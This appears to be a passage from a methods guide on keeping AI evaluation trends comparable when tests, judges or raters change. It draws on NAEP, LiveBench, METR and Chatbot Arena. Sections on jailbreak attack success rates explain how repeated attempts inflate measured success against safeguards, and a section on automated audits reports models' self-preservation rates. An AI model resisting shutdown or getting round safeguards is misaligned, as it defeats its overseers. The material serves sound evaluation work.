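
A tester can measure each effect by changing one part at a time and rerunning the test on frozen reference models. At least three reference models are desirable, with low, medium and high rates of the tested behaviour, since a model already at 0% can't show a decrease.

| Part | What to change | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario writer | Have a second model write scenarios from the same description | Scoring guide, simulated user, turn limit, judge |
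| Simulated user | Run the saved scenarios with a second model as the user | Scenarios, turn limit, judge |
| Number of turns | Run the saved scenarios with both limits | Scenarios, simulated user, judge |
| Judge | Rescore the saved transcripts | Transcripts and scoring guide |
| Threshold | Recount the saved scores at 6, 7 and 8 | All scores |
| Software version | Run the saved scenarios in both versions, then generate new ones in both | Seed and all models |

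The judge and the threshold are the easiest to test because they need no new conversations. Suppose a new judge rescores 300 saved transcripts from one reference model, and 36 of them move above the threshold while 12 move below it. The rate rises by 24/300, or 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points. Running 300 new conversations for each judge would give a standard error of almost 4 points.

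Changing one component at a time can miss effects that appear only when components change together. Suppose a reference model's rate is 30% with the old set-up, 36% with only the judge changed and 38% with only the scenario writer changed. Adding the two effects predicts 44% with both changed, but the actual rate could be 50% because the new judge may score the new writer's kind of scenario especially harshly. The tester should therefore also run the complete new set-up.

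If all the reference models shift by about the same amount in logits, the tester can adjust for the shift as they would for a harder set. But if one reference model rises by 12 points and another with a similar rate falls by 5, no single adjustment is correct for both.

### Whether a model favours itself

When one model writes, conducts and grades a test, related models might score higher. The clearest evidence comes from tests of skill, such as the translation tests in which each model ranked itself first. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern on open-ended questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Using more varied texts for translation reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

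*Play Favorites* (2025) studied only judges. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

*Silencer* (2025) measures each model's performance relative to reference models on the same benchmark, so that an easy benchmark doesn't look like favouritism. Some models did worse than expected on AI-written benchmarks in general, so a tester also needs to know how a model does on tests by authors unrelated to it.

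In Bloom's comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 ran every stage, and Claude models had the lowest rates overall. Simple favouritism is an unlikely explanation, because Opus 4.1 gave itself a self-preservation rate of 85% and Claude Sonnet 4 a rate of 82%. A bias of a few points is still possible. In the self-preference test, the evaluator had access to the target's identity because it had to recognise when the target chose itself.

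The crossed design for adversarial sets, in which human writers target each model in turn, also works here. Suppose models A and B each run the whole test on both:

| Elicitation rate | A runs the test | B runs the test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Target B | 35% | 29% | 32% |

The models average 32.5% when the other model runs the test and 24.5% when they run it themselves, so the advantage of testing oneself is 8 points. Once that advantage cancels out, B shows the behaviour 7 points more often than A. As before, this assumes the advantage is the same for both models.

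### Automated audits in system cards

Laboratories publish a system card with each major model describing its safety tests. Anthropic's cards include an automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model investigates another and a judge scores the results. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of part of the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used to use a version of its previous frontier model as the investigator, to avoid having a model grade itself. Because the investigator changed as new models came out, scores in successive cards came from different tests.

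For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the audit twice, once with Claude Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview itself. The trends were consistent, and Anthropic found no sign of self-favouring. Consistent trends are good evidence about the direction of change between models, but the absolute scores can still differ between investigators.

The cards mostly compare models within one document. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model beat Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a range of audit measures, and its card for Mythos 5.1 reports a slight regression from an earlier model. Such comparisons are sound if the company ran the same version of the audit on the older models. Copying the older models' scores from earlier cards would again mean comparing results from different investigators.

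In its card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports updating its multi-turn safety tests to keep up with new kinds of adversarial behaviour, and compares Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6. The update makes the tests more relevant, but a Sonnet 4.6 score from before the update is no longer a fair baseline for Sonnet 5.

### When attack success rates are comparable

Safety testers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which attempts to get round a model's safeguards worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the reported rate from the quantity it is meant to estimate. Comparing two rates makes sense only if they accurately estimate comparable quantities. This requires the same definition of success (including the number of attempts), requests that are really harmful, and a judge whose errors don't favour either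 side.

The number of attempts can matter more than anything about the model. Suppose every attempt has a 2% chance of success. With one attempt per request, the success rate is 2%. If the tester makes 100 independent attempts and counts a request as a success when any one of them works, the rate is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87, or 87%

The model is exactly as safe in both cases. Nor can a reader convert one figure into the other without knowing how the chance of success varies between requests, as three invented models show:

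| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every request | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 4% on half the requests, 0% on the rest | 2% | 17% | 49% |
| 20% on a tenth of the requests, 0% on the rest | 2% | 9% | 10% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found this mistake in a published comparison of two attack methods, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% figure was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% figure was based on a single response. They also sent unmodified requests 50 times each to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best attack in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge. Much of an attack's apparent success can therefore come from repetition.

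Repetition also multiplies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, a model that never does anything harmful will appear to fail at least once on 63% of requests after 100 attempts. Petri Bloom averages repeated runs of a scenario by default, but users can run into the same problem if they keep the highest score instead. A behaviour that appears in 20% of runs would then appear in 67% of scenarios after five runs.

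The requests can also be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from one study, some of which were questions about using dating apps. Of ten requests in the political activities category, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A model that answers acceptable requests gets a worse score without being less safe.

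Finally, a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look worse. With a true success rate of t, the expected reported rate is

reported rate = (share of real successes caught) × t + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − t)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates are 46% and 60%, which implies these errors:

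| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes caught | 76% | 90% |
| Failures wrongly flagged | 16% | 30% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

A tester who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation by subtracting the share of responses wrongly flagged from the observed rate, then dividing by the share correctly flagged minus the share wrongly flagged. For system B, that gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. The tester needs separate error rates for each model, measured on the same kind of responses.

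*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) shows how the second requirement can fail. In a human-labelled sample, the benchmark's judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those error rates, the benchmark would report at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe even if all of them were safe. But the reported rate under attack was 18.65%, which the correction would turn into minus 42%. The error rates clearly don't apply to the whole benchmark, probably because the labelled sample contained more difficult responses and fewer plain refusals.

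### Grading against reference systems

Instead of reporting only a rate, a tester can divide it by the rate of a reference system on the same test. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the MLCommons consortium, does this for 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and privacy. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, set these grades:

| Grade | Share of responses that break the rules |
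|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1%, whatever the reference |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's share |
| Fair | From 1.5 up to 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

To set the reference, MLCommons finds the two best-scoring systems with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and takes the worse score of the two.

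Comparing a model's rate of rule-breaking with that of the reference removes much of the effect of a harder set. Suppose the reference breaks the rules in 10% of responses and model X in 4%, a ratio of 0.4. If new prompts double both rates, the ratio stays the same and X is still rated Very Good, although its own rate has risen from 4% to 8%.

The method works less well when rates are high. Under the Rasch model, if the reference reaches 60% on a set, X would reach 36%. The ratio is then 0.6, and X's grade falls to Good even though neither system has changed. Once the reference rate is above a third, no model can be graded Poor, because three times that rate would exceed 100%.

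Ghosh and colleagues point out that the judge's errors also affect the reference, which substantially reduces their effect on grades, but the errors don't cancel completely. If the judge catches every violation but also flags 5% of safe responses, the reference's 10% becomes 14.5% and X's 4% becomes 8.8%. The ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.61, and X again drops to Good. False alarms move every ratio towards 1, which makes differences between systems harder to see.

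The choice of reference can matter as much as the prompts. In the results on MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Gemma 2 9B was small enough to help set the reference. It was graded Very Good, so the reference's rate must have been at least twice Gemma's. If one more small system had done as well as Gemma, the reference's rate would have fallen by at least half, and a system that had just matched the old reference would have dropped from Good to Fair.

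Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, which will raise the standard. The grades therefore help a buyer who wants to know whether a system is competitive today, though MLCommons warns that "Good" doesn't mean free of risk. They don't work as a fixed safety threshold, because a model can lose its grade when its competitors improve, and an entire industry can get worse without any grades changing.

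The newer jailbreak benchmark uses the same bands, but its class of small systems goes up to about 31 billion parameters, so grades from the two benchmarks have different reference points. Its reference is also imprecise, because each system answered only 264 unmodified prompts. With that many prompts, a rate of 11% has a standard error of 1.9 points, around a sixth of the rate.

Attacks raised the average unsafe rate by 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and by 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller rise as an improvement in safety, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed. The three small systems in version 1.0 had an average rise of about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 figure.

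Rates and grades measure different things, so it is best to publish both, along with the reference's own rate. Readers can then tell whether a new grade is due to the model or the reference.

### The minimum record

*Audit Cards* (2025) draws on 28 earlier works to recommend six kinds of context for an evaluation: who the auditors were, its scope, its methods, the resources they had access to, the integrity of the process and how others reviewed it. For a score from an AI-generated test, the record should contain at least the following:

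- **Target:** the exact version, date, system prompt, reasoning effort and any output filters. On AILuminate, Mistral Large was graded Good with output moderation and Fair without it.
- **Generator:** the full configuration file, the software version and the saved scenarios.
- **Other models:** the model and settings for each role, and any relation to the target. MLCommons bars models that helped create its attack prompts from being tested, but Maple and colleagues disclose that one slipped through.
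- **Attempts:** the number per request, the turn limit, the rule for stopping early and the rule for combining repeated results.
- **Judge:** the scoring guide, the threshold, the full distribution of scores, and error rates against human ratings for each target.
- **Exclusions:** how many conversations the tester removed and why. Gupta and colleagues found that removing unrealistic ones, and those in which the target seemed to recognise a test, slightly raised the rate of self-preference.
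- **Precision:** the number of distinct scenarios, the number of repeats and the standard error.
- **References:** the results of frozen reference models under the same set-up, with the date of each run.

Some test material is too dangerous to publish, and some would help developers train models for the test. Maple and colleagues do not publish their attack prompts or the judge's configuration, but keep both for authorised reviewers.

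## Keeping a trend line when the test is refreshed or rebuilt

A good record shows what changed between two versions of a test, but not how much the change moved the scores. Even a small change can have a large effect, as American school testers found in the 1980s. Their way of fixing the problem is still the best model for anyone who has to change a test and keep its trend.

### The reading scores that fell in 1986

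The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a US government survey that tests national samples of pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. Its reading trend goes back to 1971. Between 1984 and 1986, reading scores fell sharply among 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly among 13-year-olds.

Officials did not believe the fall in reading scores, according to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988), a news report from the time. The 13-year-olds' results looked normal, as did results in other subjects, and test publishers and state officials had seen no similar decline on their own tests. Officials also reasoned that every teacher in the country would have noticed such a large drop in two years.

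The organisation that ran the survey checked for mistakes, and in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. That left the changes to the test, but they concluded that the existing data could not show how much those changes had affected the scores.

A government panel had the same difficulty explaining the drop in scores between 1984 and 1986. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that the panel particularly suspected two changes in the 1986 test, which took place 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and made pupils answer more background questions. The panel also thought the 1984 scores might have been unusually high. One member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented, arguing that the decline was real and partly due to schools teaching less phonics.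 The panel's chairman replied that curricula don't change that fast. With only the 1984 and 1986 results to go on, neither side could prove its case.

NAEP settled most of the argument in 1988 by giving both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to samples of pupils. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) analysed the results, and *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) summarised them. Reading had probably declined slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages and then recovered by 1988. The large drop in the 1986 scores probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. The researchers still did not fully understand the results, and NAEP left the 1986 scores out of its trend. Zwick (1992) later attributed the drop in part to changes such as the order of the questions.

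So even unchanged questions can be a poor link between test versions if the conditions around them change. Item order won't affect an AI model that starts each item in a fresh session, but a new system prompt, a different set of tools or a shorter time limit may well change its answers. The 1990 report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure". It also recommended using new items for long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

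### Giving the old and new tests in the same year

NAEP then split its programme in two. The main assessment could follow changes in teaching, while a separate long-term trend assessment kept the old questions and procedures. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, points out that a frozen test also has problems. One science question about acid rain became easier over the years, presumably because acid rain was in the news rather than because pupils had learned more science. Questions can also go out of date, and a test of what schools taught in 1984 gradually becomes less interesting. The two assessments sometimes gave different results. For example, high-school pupils gained more in writing on the main assessment than on the trend one.

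Kolen considered two options especially promising. NAEP could replace a few trend questions at a time under tight specifications and equate the versions. Or it could drop the separate trend test and run the old and new main assessments side by side whenever it made a substantial change. The second option gives more freedom, but it would need a lot of research first, and a link between substantially different tests is much weaker than an equating.

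By 2004 the trend test needed more than a few new questions. NAEP removed outdated reading passages, dropped the "I don't know" option in mathematics, moved the background questions to the end and stopped using an audio tape to pace the mathematics test. It also began to allow accommodations for pupils with disabilities and those still learning English. NAEP's *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* describes how it kept the trend:

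1. It randomly assigned pupils to two groups. One took the "bridge" test, with the old questions and procedures, and the other took the modified test. About 14,000 pupils took the bridge test in each subject, and more than 20,000 took the modified one.
2. It set aside the pupils who had received accommodations and put the two tests on one scale by making their average scores equal.
3. It put those pupils back and recalculated the averages.
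4. It compared the two tests' results for boys, girls, ethnic groups, regions and types of school.

| Average score | Reading, bridge | Reading, modified | Mathematics, bridge | Mathematics, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 9 | 219 | 216 | 241 | 239 |
| Age 13 | 259 | 257 | 281 | 279 |
| Age 17 | 285 | 283 | 307 | 305 |

Only the 3-point difference in reading at age 9 was statistically significant. NAEP took the close agreement as support for the link, but the averages are weak evidence, because the second step made them equal and the gaps in the table mostly reflect the pupils NAEP put back in the third step. The results for separate groups do test the link, because nothing in the procedure forces boys or rural pupils to score the same on both versions. There were few exceptions for the number of comparisons, though 9-year-old boys, for example, did 4 points worse on both modified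 tests. NAEP continued the trend with the modified test.

AI testers can do this with far fewer test takers. They don't need random groups, because the same frozen model can take both versions.

### Replacing a sixth of LiveBench at a time

LiveBench changes its questions by design, so its maintainers can't follow the advice to leave the measure alone. Each update replaces about a sixth of the questions, so the whole set turns over in roughly six months. To keep the leaderboard consistent, White and colleagues planned to maintain 40 to 50 models on it, usually about two versions of each model family, and to evaluate them on about 200 questions a month. Every model on the current board would then have a score on the current questions. Older models eventually leave the board, and their last scores come from questions that may no longer be in use.

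The first two updates were less regular than the average suggests. The first added 90 questions, including 50 in a new spatial reasoning task, bringing the total to 1,000. The second replaced 132 questions, all in mathematics.

The rankings barely changed, with a rank correlation above 0.997 at each update. This is reassuring but not surprising, because most of the questions stayed the same and the models ranged from half a billion to hundreds of billions of parameters, so many were easy to tell apart. A correlation of 0.997 also allows more reordering than it seems to. With 40 models, 16 pairs of neighbours could swap places and the correlation would still be about 0.997.

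Among models present in every release, the mean and median scores both fell by about 1.2% over the two updates. If we read this as percentage points, and about 220 of the 1,000 questions were new, the new questions were around 5 points harder than the old ones. This estimate is rough because LiveBench averages its scores by task and category, not by question. But if every update had the same effect, an unchanged model would lose about 5 points with each full refresh, or 10 points a year. A chart of the best score in each release would then hide 10 points of progress a year.

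The table shows what a reader can conclude from two releases a year apart. Model X appears only in the first release, Y only in the second, and Z in both.

| Observation | Tempting conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Y leads Z in the second release | Y is better than Z | Yes, if the gap is larger than chance would produce |
| Z's score fell by 8 points | Z got worse | No, the questions probably got harder |
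| Y's score is 2 points above X's | Y is slightly better than X | No, Y may be much better |
| Z led X, and Y now leads Z | Y is better than X | Yes, if Z is unchanged and the two leads together exceed their combined error |
| The average score on the board rose | The same models would now score higher | No, weaker models may have left the board |

White and colleagues avoided the mistake in the last row by calculating the drop only from models that had been in every release. This precaution is easy to forget because the average of the whole leaderboard is the most readily available figure.

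### METR rebuilds its task suite

LiveBench changes gradually, whereas METR changed much of its best-known test at once in January 2026 and published enough detail to show how this affected the trend.

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's original estimates, horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

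The first version, Time Horizon 1, had 170 tasks. For version 1.1, METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, which left 228. Fewer than half of these, 102, were unchanged. METR made the change mainly because it had too few hard tasks. The number that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The extra tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

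METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, the oldest ones would have needed different software to use the tools, and some had never been near the frontier. The table gives the horizons of seven models in both versions.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
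| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The weakest models' estimated time horizons went down and the strongest models' went up, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as progress being 20% more rapid, which is about how much the doubling time shortened. The difference in yearly growth is larger, since horizons multiply by 4.6 a year at the old rate and by 6.9 at the new one. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89.

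Some of the change could come from the choice of models, because METR fitted the two trends to overlapping but not identical lists. Comparing the same models in the table gives a rough check. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled 4.7 times in the old version and 5.9 times in the new one, an increase of 27%. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, it doubled 5.7 times and 6.5 times, an increase of 13%. The dates are the same in both versions, so only the tasks, the software or chance could have made the trend steeper.

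METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and calls this a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. The new doubling time lies within the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR warns that even a shift well inside that interval can be a real effect of the change, because the interval allows for drawing an entirely new set of tasks and the two suites share most of theirs.

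### How a spliced trend hid the difference

METR also reported a longer trend, from 2019 onwards, and there the change disappears. The doubling time was 196 days in both versions.

METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it combined their version 1 estimates with the version 1.1 estimates for later models. Joining an old series to a new one like this is called *splicing*. The three oldest points are therefore identical in both trends, and they are far enough from the others to keep the trend line from moving much.

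An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose five models came out in 2019, 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025. On a new suite, the 2023 model's horizon drops by 0.9 doublings and the 2025 model's rises by 0.4, shifts about the size of METR's. The 2024 model's horizon doesn't change, and the tester doesn't rerun the first two models.

| Models in the fitted trend | Change in slope |
|---|---|
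| 2023, 2024 and 2025 | 0.65 doublings a year faster |
| All five | 0.02 doublings a year faster |

Lowering the 2023 model's point tilts the short trend line because the model is at one end, but it mostly moves the long trend line down because the model is near the middle. METR noticed that the spliced points fit a straight line slightly less well than before, which is a useful warning sign but easy to miss.

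A more careful splice would convert the old estimates to the new scale before joining the series. A single conversion factor would not work, because METR's estimate fell for GPT-4 and rose for GPT-5. Costa's analysis of the two versions found a slope of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale. If that slope also held for the oldest models, their estimates would fall too, and the long trend would have a doubling time of about 162 days. But nobody has run GPT-2 on the new suite to test that conversion, or to test the assumption that the oldest models need no conversion, which the 196-day figure depends on.

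### Separating the software from the tasks

METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute. It wanted to know how much of the shift came from this, so it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems and three on the new tasks in both. Three models therefore have results for all four combinations, in minutes:

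| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concludes that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes. That looks right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon hardly changed, and for o3 on the new tasks. But changing only the software lowered GPT-4o's horizon about as much as changing only the tasks did. In a task-by-task comparison on the old suite, both GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR suggests that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the prompts and tools around them.

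These horizons have wide confidence intervals, and some of the differences are noise between runs. The design is still worth copying, because METR could not have separated the two causes by testing only the old combination and the new one.

Even version 1.1 had few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and in November 2026 METR reported results on new, harder ones. If the doubling time on the new tasks differs from 131 days, the change in tasks may be the reason. Checking this requires models with results on both suites.

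### Stitching many benchmarks together

METR could rerun old models on a new version of its own test, but someone who wants a trend across many organisations' benchmarks usually has only published scores. Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, build a trend from these scores by treating each benchmark as one very large item in a two-parameter model. The benchmark score replaces the chance of success. They call the discrimination value the slope and a model's ability its capability.

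Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3. The first GPT-4, which Ho and colleagues place at 1.60, should score about 23% on it, and GPT-5, at 2.65, should score about 88%. A benchmark with a wide mix of easy and hard questions has a smaller slope, so the same two models' scores would be closer together.

Models with scores on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. An old benchmark may be too easy to distinguish between this year's models, and a new one too hard to distinguish between those of three years ago, but models from the years between have useful scores on both. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores, which cover only about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these would add little to the links.

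The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so they were fixed by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. One unit on the scale is therefore one logit on WinoGrande, but it can be several logits on a benchmark with a steeper slope.

The method doesn't use release dates, so a smooth trend over time is a finding and not an assumption. The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues checked the scale in three main ways:

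- **Known models:** the ranking broadly matched users' experience. GPT-5 came out above o3, for example.
- **Benchmark scores:** the formula explained 71% of the variation in scores, on average, for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40.
- **Time horizons:** they fitted a line from capability to METR's horizons on about 60% of the models that had both, and kept the rest for checking. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For single benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%.

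The last check is the most valuable because METR's tests were not part of the input. But it is easier to pass than it sounds, since any two measures that rise steadily over the same years will be closely correlated.

The top of the scale is the least certain part, and it matters most for the latest point on the trend. When nearly every model fails a new benchmark, the scores show that it is hard but not how hard, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones. Models that do fairly well on those benchmarks could then look more capable than they are. The choice of benchmarks also affects the weights. If one benchmark were split into two similar halves and both were entered, the skills it tests would count twice. Published scores also come from runs with different prompts, tools and computing budgets, and the formula treats these differences as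 noise.

A stitched scale is therefore better for measuring a long trend than for detecting a recent change in speed. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress almost doubled after April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But in simulated data without any acceleration, their method detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

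The scale also needs a version label. Epoch AI applies the method to continuously updated data in its Epoch Capabilities Index, and each new fit can slightly shift the estimates for old models, as in any concurrent calibration. One model's value from last spring and another's from this autumn may therefore be on different scales.

### When the raters become stricter

A trend can break even if the tester changes nothing, because the people who grade the answers may change their standards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for this in 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare two anonymous models' answers to a prompt they wrote, then choose the better answer, call a tie or say that both are bad.

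Voters judged the same models more harshly over time. Within the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of about 17%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The trend was still 1.63 points a month after adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, so harder questions don't seem to fully explain it. The log contained no prompt text, however, so the adjustment could have missed some change in the questions. A change in who visited doesn't explain the trend either, since the same visitors became harsher by 1.90 points a month. It is unclear whether people demanded more or noticed more mistakes.

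For a trend line, it matters more that the drift was much the same for every model, because a tester can then measure it on some models and remove it from others. Chen and colleagues did this for 18 fixed models with many votes:

1. They set aside one model and all the pairs that included it.
2. From the remaining fixed pairs, they estimated how much harsher the votes were in each month.
3. They subtracted those monthly amounts from the votes on the model they had set aside.
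4. They checked whether its results still had a trend, then repeated the process for the next model.

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in "both are bad" votes | 1.40 points a month | 0.19 points a month |
| Models with a significant rise | 17 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Models with a significant fall | – | 1 of 18 |

Over a year, the uncorrected trend would make an unchanged model look almost 17 points worse, compared with about 2 points for the corrected trend. The tester doesn't need to know why the votes changed to make the correction, because harder prompts and stricter visitors would both show up in the other models' results. The correction fails if the change affects some models more than others, and the four models with a remaining trend may be examples.

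Preferences between two answers were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that chose a winner had no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. A ranking could therefore stay reliable despite a drift that would make a pass rate misleading. Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes alone would suggest that AI had made no progress. It was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although an average model at the end of that period would have been expected to score about 78% against an average model at the start.

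Chen and colleagues recommend continuing to test frozen models and publishing two figures, one on a fixed standard and one on the current standard. The second is useful because users' needs may have grown. They also suggest a stricter anchor, having people judge the same saved answers again. A tester with hired raters can do this cheaply by mixing some of last year's answers, unlabelled, into this year's batch.

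### Changing a test without losing the trend

Most of the work has to happen before the old version is retired. The procedure below combines NAEP's bridge study with what METR and LiveBench do.

1. **Try new items without counting them.** Run them alongside the scored items for at least one release. This reveals broken items and gives a first estimate of their difficulty.
2. **Choose the overlap models early.** Include several developers and the whole range of scores, with the weakest models that still run. Check which ones their developers plan to withdraw. METR tested two models on its new tasks in the old software because they were about to disappear.
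3. **Run every overlap model on both versions.** Use fresh runs for both, with the same prompts, tools and budget. An old score from the archive may reflect software that has since changed.
4. **Test other changes separately.** If the software or the grader changes too, run at least three models on all the combinations.
5. **Compare the shifts.** If weak and strong models shift by about the same number of logits, one adjustment will do. If the shift grows with ability, the conversion needs a slope as well. If similar models shift in opposite directions, the versions probably measure different things.
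6. **Fit the trend twice to the same models,** once with each version's scores, and report both results with their start dates. Don't rely on a long spliced trend to show whether the change mattered.
7. **Publish both series for the overlap period,** with a version label on every score.

The published table could look like this invented example. The three overlap models have shifts of 0.39, 0.41 and 0.44 logits, so the tester uses the average, 0.41.

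| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, no longer available | 20% | 14% (projected) |
| Overlap model 1 | 40% | 31% |
| Overlap model 2 | 60% | 50% |
| Overlap model 3 | 80% | 72% |
| New model | 86% (projected) | 80% |

The two projected scores need their labels because both models fall outside the range where the tester checked the conversion. A reader can also see that the new model is clearly better than overlap model 3, even though it matches that model's old score of 80%. If later data change the conversion, the tester should publish the new projections under a new label and leave the measured scores unchanged. Otherwise, published scores can change when the models' answers have not, as when ForecastBench's index moved by almost 5 points while the forecasts stayed the same.

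One overlap is enough if the test changes only once, but if it changes every month, error accumulates with each link. The test's maintainers should then also rerun a few models on a stored early version about once a year.

Sometimes the old and new versions have no usable overlap because the old models are gone, the old items have leaked, or the new version tests a different skill. The tester should then end the old line, leave a visible gap, and start a new line, with a note giving the date and reason for the break. NAEP did something similar when it left the 1986 reading scores out of its trend, and the later points remained usable.

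Comparisons within each version remain valid after such a break. Kolen cites the statistician Harvey Goldstein's argument that, over long periods, changes in the gap between two groups may be more informative than changes in the overall level. An AI tester could likewise track the gap between the best open and closed models by running both on each new version. The gap should be measured in logits, because a gap in percentage points also depends on how hard the set is.
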